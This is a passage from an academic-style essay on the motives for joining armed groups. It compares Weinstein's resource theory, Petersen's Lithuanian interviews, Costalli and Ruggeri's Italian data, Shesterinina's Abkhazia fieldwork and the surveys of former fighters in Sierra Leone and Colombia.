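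Weinstein distinguishes two kinds of potential recruits: investors, who are committed to the group's aims and will accept hardship now in return for rewards later, and consumers, who want something immediately. Each recruit knows which he is, but the leaders don't, because anyone can claim to believe in the cause. Economists call this problem adverse selection, in which one side of a bargain hides something the other needs to know and the terms on offer attract the wrong people.

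What leaders can offer recruits depends on what they have when the war begins. Some have economic endowments, such as minerals, drug profits or a foreign patron. Others have only social endowments, meaning shared beliefs and ties of ethnicity, religion or community. A group with money can pay at once, while a poor group can only promise later rewards, which strangers have little reason to believe in but people who share its ties or beliefs may.

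An invented example shows how a rebel group's resources affect who joins it. In one district, 150 young people would join for the promise of a better government and perhaps some land, and 600 others would join only for pay. A poor group gets the 150. A rich group that offers wages to everybody gets all 750 as volunteers. If it has only 200 rifles and cannot tell which volunteers are committed, it fills its ranks sooner than the poor group, but only about 40 of its 200 fighters will be committed. Weinstein's 2005 article *Resources and the Information Problem in Rebel Recruitment* compares this to the "resource curse", by which mineral wealth can weaken a state's institutions.

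The difference in recruits affects how a group behaves. Weinstein calls a group full of consumers opportunistic. Its leaders have to tolerate theft because their fighters would otherwise leave. Villagers don't trust the fighters to take only what they need, so the fighters take food by force. With few local ties, they struggle to identify government informers, so they punish the wrong people. Villagers resist, and the fighters become more violent. In an activist group, fighters largely keep to shared norms, commanders can safely delegate, and villagers may agree to supply food in return for order and restraint. Weinstein expects these habits to last. An activist group can decay into an opportunistic one, but he thinks the reverse is difficult.

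His activists are not quite the same as people who join from conviction. An investor may hope for a government post or a farm after victory, which is the reward R in Tullock's equation. The division is mainly between people who can wait for a reward and those who can't. Someone may join an unpaid army out of moral outrage, but also out of ambition and patience.

### Four rebel groups

Weinstein compared four groups in three countries, drawing on interviews with nearly two hundred fighters and civilians.

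| Group | Recruits | Main support | Weinstein's description of its violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Resistance Army (NRA), Uganda, 1981–86 | University students and others, through a secret urban network and ethnic appeals | Ethnic ties | Selective |
| Renamo, Mozambique, 1976–92 | Exiles in Rhodesia, with offers of salaries | Foreign patron | Indiscriminate and brutal |
| Shining Path, Peru, national organisation, 1980–92 | Highland villagers, through schools that taught its ideology | Ideology | Selective |
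| Shining Path, Upper Huallaga Valley committee, from 1980 | Anyone willing, in alliance with coca farmers | Drug trade | Selective at first, later indiscriminate |

Most of the exiles Renamo hired had already fought for the Portuguese against Mozambique's liberation movement, so they had military experience and a grudge as well as a paid job.

Weinstein interviewed a man he calls Luis, who was seventeen when Renamo fighters came without warning to his village in Mozambique in 1979. They cut off a local leader's ear, killed seven people in public for having relatives on the government's side and took away young boys. They later robbed Luis's family of all its food. A commander explained the war at a public meeting, and many villagers disliked the government, but Luis could not reconcile the commander's message with what the fighters did.

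In Uganda, a villager whom Weinstein calls Samuel and his father met a group of NRA rebels one night. A local leader among the rebels asked for their support and warned that the rebels would kill the whole family if they reported the group. The two soon began supplying food. Government soldiers were killing and raping in the village, and had shot a man who offered to lead them to a rebel camp. Samuel came to admire the rebels' discipline and joined the council that ran the village for them. He first helped under threat, and the army's conduct gave him reasons of both safety and outrage to continue. The NRA won his support through a credible threat to kill his family as well as through the discipline that Weinstein attributes to its recruits.

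Selective violence can also kill many people. About 69,000 people died in the Peruvian war, and the number Shining Path killed was not significantly different from the number the state killed. Weinstein writes that the national organisation used violence to cleanse the countryside, but systematically, and that it punished errors. This fits his claim about discipline much better than his claim that activist groups commit far fewer abuses.

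The two Peruvian cases make the most useful comparison because both groups belonged to the same movement and nominally shared its ideology, while only one could live off coca. The other pairs differed in too many other ways. Renamo also abducted boys, and someone taken by force is neither an investor nor a consumer. Some of its brutality may have come from the need to hold captives rather than from recruiting opportunists. *Handling and Manhandling Civilians in Civil War* (Humphreys and Weinstein 2006) uses a survey of former fighters in Sierra Leone to compare many units within one war. Units whose members were recruited with material rewards abused civilians more.

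If opportunists care less about victory, groups that recruit them should be less likely to win. The four cases give this only mixed support. The NRA took power in 1986, while Renamo fought for sixteen years without taking power. But Shining Path's disciplined national organisation lost its war, while Weinstein lists the conflict in the Huallaga Valley as ongoing when his book appeared.

### Can rich groups choose their recruits?

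Weinstein's argument depends on leaders being unable to tell who is committed, but sometimes they can find out from people in the community. Forney (2015), in *Who Can We Trust with a Gun?*, studied three militias that fought between 1992 and 2001 in Sierra Leone, where diamonds could attract opportunists. Their recruiters asked local contacts about volunteers' motives and skills, and turned away people they didn't trust even when opportunists were numerous. Forney adds that the quality of an armed group's recruits can change greatly while its resources stay the same for years, which a theory based on resources alone cannot explain. However, these were civil militias on the government's side, and clandestine rebels may find it harder to check volunteers' backgrounds.

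Paul Staniland's research on Kashmir similarly suggests that money magnifies a group's existing cohesion or division. Blattman's *Paul Staniland studies armed groups in Kashmir in a new paper* approvingly quotes his argument that organisations with strong earlier social ties can absorb a great deal of money without losing discipline, whereas fragmented ones fall into infighting.

The clearest counterexample to the theory that rich groups buy recruits, and so attract opportunists, is the FARC, Colombia's left-wing guerrillas. The Colombian scholar Francisco Gutiérrez Sanín compared it with the right-wing paramilitaries who fought it. Both groups recruited mainly among the rural poor and profited from cocaine, so the theory would predict opportunists in both. The paramilitaries paid their fighters, but the FARC did not, although it could have afforded to. It also forbade its fighters to keep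 loot, and they faced hard conditions and harsh punishment for desertion.

Weinstein's theory may still fit the FARC's origins, because it concerns what a group has at the start. The FARC began in the 1960s as a poor peasant movement and became rich from coca only later, so its habits may date from its years of poverty. Its long survival as a rich army of unpaid fighters is harder to explain, because Weinstein considers activist groups vulnerable to shocks that change their membership. Unpaid service also does not prove belief, since the FARC recruited many minors and some people who might have left were afraid to.

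A further objection is that a group can train, indoctrinate and discipline people who came for money until they fight for its aims, much as the unwanted patrol in Cotzal, Guatemala, became a source of solidarity for its members. Gates and Nordås (2014), in *Recruitment, Retention, and Religion in Rebel Groups*, observe that scholars have neglected how groups keep people committed after they join. If training works, recruits' initial motives matter less than Weinstein believes. He would reply that an opportunistic group cannot impose such training because its members would leave. That is plausible where members can easily leave, but much less so where deserters are killed.

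Kalyvas and Kocher also doubt that undisciplined groups can last except against very weak states, because a competent army would quickly destroy a force whose members steal, desert and alienate the villagers who hide them. If they are right, Weinstein's curse may apply only where almost any rebel group would survive. Weinstein had tried to avoid this problem by choosing three countries where, he says, the state was weak enough for rebels to establish a rural base but strong enough to threaten them seriously. He accepts that almost anyone can start a rebellion where a government hardly rules outside the capital, and in his last chapter he finds that groups built on social ties get crowded out in such places. He and his critics therefore agree that the state's strength affects which groups last, but disagree about whether it explains the contrast between the four groups he studied.

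### Ideology as a tool and as a commitment

Ideology has a minor role in Weinstein's theory. Leaders use it to recruit and to hold a group together, but whether they can do so depends on the resources they have. He anticipated the objection that he had neglected belief and leadership, and answered that both must themselves be explained. Anyone who attributes Shining Path's discipline to its Maoism must also explain why a disciplined Maoist movement arose in Peru rather than elsewhere.

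Gutiérrez Sanín and Wood answered this view in *Ideology in Civil War* (2014). They define an ideology as a set of ideas that identifies a group of people, such as a class or nation, describes the wrongs or dangers it faces, sets aims on its behalf and offers at least a vague programme for reaching them. Even a leader who believes none of it could use it to turn recruits with different motives into a unit that obeys orders, to choose among competing goals and to show outsiders whom the group might ally with. Gutiérrez Sanín and Wood accept this account but think it is incomplete, because some leaders and members are committed to their ideology, and this limits what they will do even when another course would serve them better.

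The two views differ on what a group will do when its ideology becomes a disadvantage. A group that uses ideology as a tool should drop it once another tool works better, for example when it gets enough money to hire people, while a group committed to its ideology should keep it even at some loss. The FARC's refusal to pay looks like commitment, since wages would presumably have brought in more recruits. But by Weinstein's own reasoning, offering no pay puts off opportunists, so a leader who cared only about winning might also refuse to pay.

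Comparisons within Peru and Colombia suggest that resources and ideology each matter when the other is roughly constant. The two branches of Shining Path in Peru had the same ideology, but the one with access to drug money became less disciplined. In Colombia, the FARC and the paramilitaries both had access to drug money but differed in ideology, and only the paramilitaries paid their fighters. Neither comparison fully isolates one factor. The Colombian paramilitaries, for example, also had the support of landowners and parts of the state, which made their war less dangerous and reduced their need for committed fighters.

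Commitment to an ideology does not necessarily make a group less violent. Shining Path's beliefs gave it a reason to kill as well as rules about whom to kill. A theory that links abuse to opportunists will tend not to account for this.

An article on Good Authority, a political science site, suggests that grievance and existing social networks tend to bring together a group's founding core, while protection, money and services attract the later recruits it needs to grow. A group's manifesto may therefore be a poor guide to why its ordinary members joined.

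Sarah Parkinson's *Practical Ideology in Militant Organizations* (2021), based on fieldwork among Palestinians in Lebanon, makes the division between believers and opportunists even harder to apply. She describes militants who were clearly attached to their organisations but had not studied the official doctrine and did not consistently believe in it. They had absorbed its outlook through everyday habits, stories and judgements about who was close to them and who was not. Researchers who asked such militants about doctrine might classify them as uncommitted, while commanders who had served beside them might disagree.

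## Interviews and archives from Lithuania, Italy and Abkhazia

People who are deciding whether to help an armed group often ask others how great the danger is, who else is going and what will happen to their parents. Roger Petersen studied such decisions in Lithuania, Stefano Costalli and Andrea Ruggeri in Italy, and Anastasia Shesterinina in Abkhazia, on the Black Sea. In all three places people weighed danger, but often it was danger to somebody else, which makes it harder to separate the security motive from conviction.

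### Lithuania: counting on the neighbours

In *A Community-Based Theory of Rebellion*, Petersen (1993) argued that political scientists had spent too much effort on why people rebel. Small groups have exploited larger ones for most of recorded history, so in his view people always have reasons to rebel, and the puzzle is how they find the courage. He developed his answer in *Resistance and Rebellion* (2001), mainly by studying Lithuania, which the Soviet Union occupied in 1940, Germany in 1941 and the Soviet Union again from 1944.

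Petersen placed people on a scale of seven roles. Algimantas Gureckas, reviewing the book in Lituanus (2005), a Lithuanian quarterly, describes them as follows.

| Role | What the person does |
|---|---|
| +3 | Fights in a full-time guerrilla unit or an armed insurrection |
| +2 | Belongs to a local armed unit or supports one directly |
| +1 | Takes part in low-risk opposition, such as graffiti or mass rallies |
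| 0 | Stays neutral |
| −1 | Attends the regime's rallies or takes a post in its administration |
| −2 | Joins a local armed militia for the regime |
| −3 | Joins the regime's armed forces or takes part in its executions |

People usually move along this scale in steps, and Petersen thought different causes matter at each one. The move from neutrality to small acts of defiance begins with resentment, the feeling that the people in power belong to a group with no right to rule. Resentful people still want to know how many others will act, because a regime can punish twenty demonstrators more easily than twenty thousand. A national holiday or a well-known monument helps because people can expect a crowd on that day or at that place.

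Crowds are little help to a farmer with a rifle in his barn, because he needs to know whether the families who can see the barn will keep quiet, and he can judge that only for people he knows. Norms of reciprocity also matter more at this stage. If a neighbour hid the farmer's brother last winter, the farmer owes that neighbour help, and people will remember if he refuses.

Petersen wanted to explain why one village produces rebels and the next produces none. An invented example shows how this can happen when people's willingness to act depends on how many others already have. Ten young men belong to a village association. One will act whatever the others do, another will act if one person already has, another if two have, and so on up to a man who will act only if nine have. All ten end up in the rebel band. In the next village the men are the same, except that the man who needed one person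 to act before him needs two. The two villages are almost equally resentful, but in the second the boldest man acts alone and is probably arrested.

The neighbours in this example make joining less dangerous, but staying neutral is no more dangerous than before and is still the safer choice for each man. Security is therefore not his motive for joining. Safety in numbers lets him act on a resentment or an obligation he already had.

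Petersen interviewed twenty émigré resistance leaders in the United States. He interviewed twenty more resisters in Lithuania in 1991 and 1992, along with some bystanders and collaborators, one of whom had served in a Soviet militia. He used the interviews to reconstruct the social networks of the 1940s. Interviews with so few people can show how a village organised itself, and disagreements between witnesses can expose a false account, but they cannot show how often obligation mattered more than fear.

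On the night of 13 January 1991, Petersen himself joined the unarmed crowds defending the television tower and parliament in Vilnius, where Soviet troops killed fourteen people. He explained in a note that, as a student of rebellion, he would have felt ashamed to let fear keep him away.

### Italy: the war dead and the party

Italy surrendered to the Allies on 8 September 1943. German forces occupied the north and centre and installed Mussolini at the head of a puppet state, and partisan bands formed to fight both. In *Indignation, Ideologies, and Armed Mobilization*, Costalli and Ruggeri (2015) report about 117,000 battle deaths and 10,000 victims of one-sided violence, and examine why some places produced many more partisans than others.

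In their account, indignation pushes people away from the existing order, and a radical ideology then draws them towards armed struggle. They define indignation as what a person feels when someone unjustly harms a third party, while anger concerns harm to oneself or close relatives. They chose indignation over fear because frightened people may fight, submit or run away. An indignant person still has no plan, they argue, until committed activists explain the injustice and offer a way to act on it.

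Nobody had measured indignation in 1943, so Costalli and Ruggeri used as a proxy the number of soldiers from each province who had died at the front before the surrender, as a share of its population. They thought entering the war was the Fascist policy that caused the most indignation. For radical ideology, they used the combined Communist and Socialist vote in 1921, the last democratic election before the dictatorship. They compared these figures with the number of partisan bands in each of Italy's 92 provinces in 1944.

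Costalli and Ruggeri report that an increase of one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) in the left-wing vote raised the expected number of bands by 194 per cent, while an increase of one standard deviation in war deaths raised it by 120 per cent. The ranking is reversed in their simulation, which predicts about two bands in an average province, four in one with a high left-wing vote and seven in one with many war dead. The percentages match the simulation much better if they are swapped, so war deaths were probably the stronger predictor. Votes for the Fascists or the liberals in 1921 did not predict the number of bands, and the Catholic party's vote had a positive but not statistically significant effect.

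Including the south seriously weakens the provincial comparison, because the Allies soon held that region and partisans there had no German army to fight. The left had also been weaker in the south in 1921, so some of its apparent effect may come from the difference between north and south.

Costalli and Ruggeri dealt with this by comparing 273 municipalities in two neighbouring northern provinces, Cuneo and Savona. They counted individual partisans and, instead of votes, used the number of people the Fascist police had watched as communists or socialists. An increase of one standard deviation in war dead was associated with 107 per cent more partisans, and the same increase in watched leftists with 50 per cent more. This is better evidence, but the partisan counts are puzzling. The records they describe cover about 97,000 partisans, an average of some 355 per municipality, while their model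 predicts about 35 for a typical one. A few large towns could account for part of the gap.

War deaths may measure several things besides indignation. A dead soldier's parents and brothers suffered a wrong to their own family, so by Costalli and Ruggeri's definition their emotion was anger. One partisan, S.S., said his family lost its last sympathy for the regime when his older brother died at the front. Costalli and Ruggeri tried to separate the two emotions by counting the people whom the regime had banished for political reasons, and found that this count predicted nothing. But banishment affected few families compared with the war. The distinction matters little for the larger dispute over security versus conviction, since both emotions are forms of conviction.

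A more awkward possibility is that places with many war dead had also sent many soldiers. The survivors came home with military training and a reason to hide, because the new Fascist state wanted men for its army. A partisan called A.A. asked why youngsters would fight for it unless someone had threatened them and their families. Such men had to choose between serving, hiding and joining a band, much like the young Frenchmen who took to the hills to avoid forced labour. Costalli and Ruggeri controlled for the share of young people in each province, but not for how many men had served or were dodging the call-up.

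They tested Kalyvas and Kocher's argument directly. If German massacres had made staying at home as dangerous as fighting, places with more massacres should have had more partisans. Across provinces the relation was negative, and across municipalities it was not significant. This is a real problem for the security account, because the Germans often killed civilians in reprisal for partisan attacks, which should have produced a positive relation even if nobody joined for safety. The result isn't decisive, since the number of civilians killed does not show how their risk compared with the partisans'. A count of bands also does not show who was in them. The band that Primo Levi helped to start, which included many people looking for a hiding place, would count the same as a band of lifelong communists.

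Belief is much easier to find among leaders. Pietro Secchia's study of 1,673 leaders of the communist Garibaldi Brigades found that 1,505 were experienced party members and 1,003 had convictions for political crimes under Fascism. Ordinary recruits sound less ideological in the more than 100 archived interviews that Costalli and Ruggeri read. A.B.S. joined because his family had a grievance against the regime, and became a communist afterwards, when a commissar explained the politics. G.S. helped to found a communist cell "not because we really knew the Communist Manifesto" but because it seemed the best way to fight Fascism.

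These accounts suggest that the party's organisation attracted recruits as much as its teaching did. Its members knew how to work in secret, and many knew only two or three others, so that an arrest would not expose the rest. In Genoa a solidarity committee supported 165 partisan families in mid-1944 and about 1,000 within a year. This support was a selective incentive, a benefit reserved for those who took part. The 1921 vote could therefore predict partisan recruitment because it shows where people held radical beliefs, where they could find a competent organisation, or where their families would be supported.

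### Abkhazia: who is under threat?

In Petersen's account, villagers decide how much risk to accept, so they must know roughly what the risk is. Shesterinina thinks that many people at the start of a war don't. Georgian troops crossed the eastern border of Abkhazia, then an autonomous republic within Georgia, on 14 August 1992 and landed from the sea in the west the next day. Many Abkhaz at first thought this was another brief clash like one in 1989. The republic had 93,000 Abkhaz and 240,000 Georgians, and the Georgian state had five million people and most of the weapons.

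Shesterinina (2016), in *Collective Threat Framing and Mobilization in Civil War*, estimates that at least 13 per cent of the Abkhaz population fought in the war. She bases this on the number of Abkhaz killed or injured over the whole war, about 12,000, so it is weak evidence of how many fought in the first days, the period she studies.

She did eight months of fieldwork between 2010 and 2013 and recorded 150 semi-structured interviews with 142 people in four towns. Eighty-three had fought or supported the fighters, and 59 had done neither. She took referrals from several separate networks and chose among them herself, so that no single organisation could pick her interviewees. She also went to workplaces to find kinds of people the referrals had missed.

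Her interviewees recalled that Vladislav Ardzinba, the chairman of Abkhazia's parliament, went on television to describe an invasion and call for resistance. Crowds then went to their local administration, where leaders confirmed the message but often turned it into a plan to defend their own town or village. Most people made up their minds with relatives and friends. One man's father gave him rifles, cheese and a loaf of bread and told him, "Go where your friends are!"

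Shesterinina argues that what people did depended on whom they believed to be in danger. She arranges the choices from the most self-regarding to the most concerned with others:

- hiding, fleeing or joining the stronger Georgian side alone
- doing the same with family or friends
- fighting on the weaker side to defend family or friends
- fighting to defend a village or town
- fighting to defend Abkhazia and the Abkhaz as a people

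Concern for family led some people to flee and others to fight. One mother told her grown son to take his child to a safer town because otherwise both would be killed, while other men stayed to guard their homes. A man's choice depended on who was threatened and on whether he thought he could protect them better by fighting or by taking them away.

Shesterinina gives three reasons to think that few fighters were seeking their own safety. Many went unarmed, and some ran behind the men with guns to pick up the weapons of the dead. They kept going after they had seen or heard of heavy losses. They also could have left, as about 10,000 people did on Russian ships by 20 August, though leaving was much harder in the blockaded east.

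This is strong evidence against self-protection as the main motive in those first days, but it doesn't refute Kalyvas and Kocher, because they excluded first movers and everyone who fought in August 1992 was a first mover. Even here, violence may have mattered more than Shesterinina allows. In the eastern village of Merkula, nobody organised a defence for a month while Georgian soldiers came and went. She attributes the eventual defence to a villager who arrived with news from the west, but the man who told the story also said that by then the soldiers had begun burning houses and killing people.

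Her comparison between fighters and non-fighters is weaker than it first appears, because 36 of the 59 non-fighters were women and none of the women she interviewed had a combat role. The useful comparison is between the 76 men who took part and the 23 who did not. She also infers what people perceived partly from what they did, treating flight as a sign that a person feared mainly for himself or his kin. This makes the theory too easy to confirm, because a man who feared for his nation but judged the fight hopeless and fled would look the same as one who cared only about his children.

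### Whose safety?

A man who guards his village because soldiers may kill his neighbours is acting for their safety, not his own. He may also believe he has a duty to them. Security and conviction can therefore overlap as motives, but his case doesn't show that they never compete.

For close family, that conclusion is nearly right. A father can compare the danger to his household if he joins with the danger if he doesn't, just as an individual would for himself. He doesn't need to believe in a cause. If the rebels warn and hide their members' families, joining is the better choice, and if the road to Russia is open, leaving is.

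The free-rider problem returns when people fight for a town or a nation, because one more fighter hardly changes anyone's safety. Suppose fighting raises a man's risk of death by five percentage points. Defeat would raise the risk for each of the 93,000 Abkhaz by ten points, and his joining lowers the chance of defeat by one in ten thousand. (All the figures except the population are invented.) If he values only his own life, the benefit of joining is 0.1 × 0.0001, or 0.00001 of a life, far less than the added risk of 0.05. If he values every other Abkhaz life at a tenth of his own, the benefit is about 9,300 times as large, or 0.093, which outweighs the risk. If he values the lives of his wife and three children as much as his own, but nobody else's, the benefit is only 0.00005, so he will fight only if fighting protects them in particular.

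Nobody made this calculation in August 1992, but it shows that wide concern for others can overcome free riding without any reward or threat, while love of one's family alone can't. The disagreement is then about why a man would value 93,000 strangers that highly, and why those strangers in particular. Abkhaz and Georgians had lived on the same streets and often married each other, but fighters explained their loyalty by the Soviet decades in which, as they saw it, Georgians had suppressed the Abkhaz language and changed Abkhaz surnames. That explanation combines a grievance with a belief about who belongs together. Conviction determined whose safety mattered to people, and their estimate of the danger then influenced what they did.

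When a fighter's family can get away, we would expect him to go with them if he is fighting to protect them, and to stay if he is fighting from duty. Abkhazia had both kinds of fighter. One told his wife, "You are most dear to me, but my motherland is dearer". One parent told a son, then studying in Russia, about the war and sent him to fight when he came home. That looks like duty overriding the family's safety, but in the same interview the parent said they had told a son of twenty to stay in the reserve at a barracks, where many families hid their sons while volunteers went to the front. Not everyone who stayed acted from belief. One mother didn't send her two sick sons to Moscow for treatment because people would have called them traitors.

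The security motive is more useful if it covers only people who join because that is safer for themselves or their household. Defending strangers then counts as conviction, even when the fighters call it protection. If security included a whole nation's safety, it would apply to nearly every soldier who believed he was defending his country. The entertainment term in Tullock's equation became just as uninformative once it could be any size.

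### Guarding against hindsight

All three studies rely to some extent on what people said long after the event, which is also a problem with the Salvadoran interviews. Petersen's witnesses were recalling events up to fifty years old. He interviewed people who had taken opposite sides, in two countries with very different public histories of the war, so they are unlikely to have shared one rehearsed story. Like Viterna, he also relied heavily on factual details, such as who had known whom. Still, he interviewed Lithuanian resisters just as the country was regaining its independence, when they had good reason to remember themselves as principled.

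Costalli and Ruggeri are the best protected against hindsight, because they use figures on votes in 1921 and deaths at the front in 1942. But these figures describe places, so Costalli and Ruggeri have to infer a recruit's feelings from his province's dead soldiers. For that inference they rely on interviews recorded by institutes devoted to the history of the resistance. They quote the interviews selectively and did not code them, because the interviewers had followed no common structure. Cremaschi and Masullo (2024), in *The Political Legacies of Wartime Resistance*, describe how "memory entrepreneurs" in Italy, the people and groups who promote commemoration, keep anti-fascist ideals alive. A partisan who has attended commemorations for decades may well remember more indignation than he felt.

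Shesterinina took the most precautions during the interviews. She concentrated on what people had done and heard over five days, and noted silences and gestures as well as words. She also compared their accounts with broadcasts and official orders from the time and with interviews that others had published earlier. To avoid hearing only the official story, she made sure 70 per cent of her interviewees held jobs outside the state. But the Abkhaz side won, its people call the war their Patriotic War, and neighbours still gossip about men who didn't fight. One non-fighter told her he had been afraid and now regretted it, but he may simply have come to accept his neighbours' judgement of him. She can establish what Ardzinba said on television that day, but not whether a particular listener thought first of his nation or of his mother.

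The three cases are good evidence that people judge danger and duty through those around them, but much weaker evidence of how many joined for each motive. The cases also favour conviction because Lithuanians, Italians and Abkhaz were all resisting an army that many of them saw as foreign, which made it fairly easy to say who "we" were. In the Argolid, Greeks denounced their own neighbours to both sides, so a man who wanted to protect his community would first have had to choose which side of it to protect.

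## Surveys of former fighters

To find out how many people joined for each reason, researchers have to ask the same questions of hundreds of fighters from both sides, and preferably of neighbours who stayed out. They were able to do this in Sierra Leone after the war ended, and in Colombia through a government programme for deserters. The answers depend a good deal on how researchers worded the question. In Sierra Leone, most of the rebels said they had never chosen to join.

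### Finding the fighters in Sierra Leone

The war in Sierra Leone lasted from 1991 until January 2002. The rebels were the Revolutionary United Front (RUF). Their main opponents, apart from the army, were pro-government militias known as the Civil Defence Forces (CDF), which drew on villages and families.

In *What the Fighters Say* (2004), Humphreys and Weinstein describe a survey they ran in the summer of 2003 with PRIDE, a Sierra Leonean organisation. Their interviewers questioned 1,043 former fighters, as well as civilians from the same areas. Humphreys and Weinstein's 2008 article *Who Fights?* compares the fighters with 184 of these civilians.

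The disarmament programme had registered about 76,000 fighters, but nobody had tracked where they went afterwards. The team estimated where they now lived and drew 63 clusters of 17 people across 45 chiefdoms and towns. In each place, they asked chiefs, youth leaders and training centres to suggest two or three times as many people as the team needed, then chose among them by lot.

Humphreys and Weinstein counted as a fighter anyone who had lived or worked with an armed group for at least a month. Their sample included people the disarmament programme had missed because they had no weapon to hand over, and 138 of those interviewed had not taken part in the programme. The definition also covers someone the RUF seized and forced to carry loads for five weeks.

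Even with random selection, the sample left out the dead, people who had crossed the border to fight in a neighbouring war, and anyone who did not consider themselves a former fighter or whose community preferred not to mention it. Local leaders supplied many of the names, and in remote places they sometimes supplied too few to select from at random. An international court was preparing to try people for crimes committed during the war, so some respondents may have worried about where their answers would end up. The interviewers spoke to people in private and avoided questions that could incriminate them.

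Surveys like this one mostly reach late joiners. If the RUF began with 300 committed members and all of them were alive in 2003, only four or five would be among the 367 RUF members in the sample, which was drawn from a registered force of about 24,000. The survey therefore provides very little evidence about why anyone started the rebellion.

### What they said

Respondents could give more than one reason for joining. The 2008 article reports these shares:

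| Reason for joining | RUF | CDF |
|---|---|---|
| Supported the group's political goals | 9.6% | 70.4% |
| Afraid of what would happen if they did not join | 41.8% | 51.2% |
| Abducted | 87.8% | 2.0% |
| Money | 0% | 0.4% |

The 2004 report had given a lower figure for political support in the CDF, 62 per cent, but the contrast between the two sides remains.

The shares of CDF militiamen who named political support and fear as reasons for joining add up to 121.6 per cent, so at least a fifth must have named both. Sorting the militiamen into those who joined for safety and those who joined for a cause would put many of them in both groups.

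It is also unclear how much of the 70.4 per cent reflects conviction. When interviewers asked about the CDF's political goals, members mostly said they were defending their communities and bringing peace. A man guarding his district out of duty and a man protecting his own children could both have given that answer, though only the second joined for security. Protection for recruits' families was among the CDF's most common promises.

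Fear is just as ambiguous, because the survey's category covers several kinds. One militiaman said, "I wanted to protect my body from bullets", which is a plain security motive. Others may have feared what their neighbours or the militia itself would do to them if they refused.

### Asking captives why they joined

Of the 367 people in the RUF column, 87.8 per cent were abducted, so the column doesn't show that the rebels had no cause. About 12 per cent, or roughly 45, volunteered. Some 35 of the 367 named political goals. If all 35 were volunteers, nearly four in five RUF volunteers joined for political reasons, a higher share than in the CDF. If all 35 were captives who later came to share the RUF's aims, none of the volunteers joined for political reasons. The published shares are consistent with any figure between these two, so they don't show that the CDF's volunteers were more committed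 than the RUF's.

Fear and abduction also overlap. Since 41.8 per cent of RUF members said they were afraid of not joining and only 12.2 per cent had not been abducted, at least 29.6 per cent must have named both. These people presumably feared the RUF itself, which makes their motive coercion. The share who mentioned fear was similar on the two sides, 42 per cent in the RUF and 51 per cent on the other side, but counting all of them as motivated by security would misclassify many in the RUF.

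Abducted fighters do not choose to join, but they may have reasons to stay. The RUF gave its members food, and over 30 per cent said it regularly gave them drugs. Close to a quarter said they had received a wife or husband after an operation. These rewards and the danger of running away help to explain how a force of abducted strangers held together for a decade, but the answers do not show why people joined.

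Some respondents may have invented their abductions, and they had good reason to, with a court sitting and neighbours to face. However, their other answers fit the claim. About 85 per cent of RUF members said that a stranger had recruited them, whereas 77 per cent of CDF members named a friend, a relative or a community leader. The pattern in the RUF was the same in the early years of the war as in the later ones. Those who reported abduction were also less likely to have returned to their home communities than those who said they had volunteered, whereas people who invented an abduction to win their neighbours' forgiveness would presumably have gone home. Some respondents probably did exaggerate, but if most RUF members had volunteered, a great many must have lied for seven in eight to report abduction.

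The CDF's 2 per cent may instead be too low. Its members had fought on the winning side and three-quarters had gone home, where the chief or uncle who recruited them might still be an important man. Someone who joined because his chief told him to might not say he was forced.

### Money, poverty and schooling

Researchers can also compare the characteristics of people who joined with those of people who did not, rather than rely on stated reasons. The 2008 article does this with regressions, which estimate how strongly each characteristic is associated with joining while holding the others constant. Some of the results fit the stated reasons poorly.

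People who had been offered money were more likely to have joined, but almost nobody gave money as a reason. Perhaps fighters were ashamed to admit that money motivated them. The offers may also partly reflect whom recruiters approached, since a civilian who never met a recruiter could not have received one. Or money may have made joining possible without being the reason for it. A farmer who wanted to defend his village might have joined only if somebody would feed his family, and he could honestly leave money out when asked why he joined.

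The material rewards seem to have been small. The RUF most often promised jobs, money and food, and 17 per cent of its members said that promises of education had been important. The CDF offered recruits bicycles and building materials. Hardly anyone in either group mentioned an offer of diamonds, and Humphreys and Weinstein found that units passed valuable goods up to their commanders. Ordinary members received at best enough to live on, though that could still matter to someone who was hungry.

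In Sierra Leone, poverty and lack of schooling also predicted joining both the rebels and the government's militias. Scholars have often read both as signs of grievance against the state, which would imply that they push people only towards the rebels. In both the RUF and the CDF, more than 30 per cent of fighters had never been to school, most had lived in houses with mud walls, and between 50 and 60 per cent belonged to the same ethnic group, the Mende. Most had supported no political party before the war. The 2008 article suggests that poverty and poor schooling may make people more willing to take part in violence generally, or easier for elites to manipulate.

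Poor people also have less to lose by fighting for either side, and since most RUF members were captives, their poverty may partly reflect who was easiest to capture. A boy in a village with no school or road was more exposed to a raiding party than a clerk's son in the capital, Freetown, and could end up in the RUF without any grievance. This does not prove that the poor had no grievances, and one respondent said he had joined because Sierra Leone's own soldiers were humiliating him.

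### Feeling safer inside

In the 2008 article, people who reported feeling safer inside an armed group were more likely to have volunteered, for both the RUF and the CDF. This is the result most directly relevant to the security motive. Kalyvas and Kocher's argument predicts it, and the evidence comes from fighters' own reports rather than uncertain death rates.

But the interviews took place in 2003, after the war, and some of these people had joined more than ten years earlier. Their sense of safety may have come from belonging to a group and not been a reason they joined.

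An invented example shows how much joining could change what people later say about safety. Suppose 200 young men consider joining the local militia, and 100 do. Beforehand, 40 of the joiners and 40 of the others think they would be safer with the militia than at home, so the belief makes no difference to who joins. After a few months with a rifle, regular meals and friends who keep watch at night, half of the other 60 joiners come to feel safer too. After the war, 70 of the joiners and 40 of the others tell an interviewer that the militia was safer. A regression on these answers would show a strong link between feeling safe and joining, but the link would be entirely a result of joining.

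Survival adds to the problem, because militiamen who lived have some reason to think the militia protected them, while civilians who survived the war at home may have drawn the opposite lesson.

The RUF result is also weaker because the sample included around 45 volunteers, so a handful of different answers could have changed it. Even a volunteer might have felt safer inside the RUF mainly because joining gave protection from the RUF's own violence.

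Events that people can date are better evidence than remembered feelings. Nearly 60 per cent of all the former fighters, and over three-quarters of those in the CDF, had been driven from their homes before they joined, so joining cannot have caused their displacement. Displacement makes staying out more dangerous, which fits the security account. But it also gives people someone to hate and takes away the harvest that might have kept them at home, so it is nearly as consistent with conviction and material reward. The fighting displaced large parts of the population, including many who never joined, so displacement helps to explain joining only to the extent that it was more common among fighters than among their neighbours.

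### One question asked three ways

*Preliminary Results of a Survey of Demobilized Combatants in Colombia* (Arjona and Kalyvas 2006) reports on 829 interviews from the summer of 2005, when the war was still going on. Fifty students interviewed 439 people in Bogotá who had deserted individually from the FARC, the ELN (a smaller guerrilla group) or the paramilitaries. In two northern cities, they interviewed another 390 people, all paramilitaries whose commanders had negotiated the disbanding of whole units. The deserters in Bogotá lived in 32 government safe houses. The team visited 17 of these, chosen at random, until a bomb exploded outside one, and did the remaining interviews at a ministry office.

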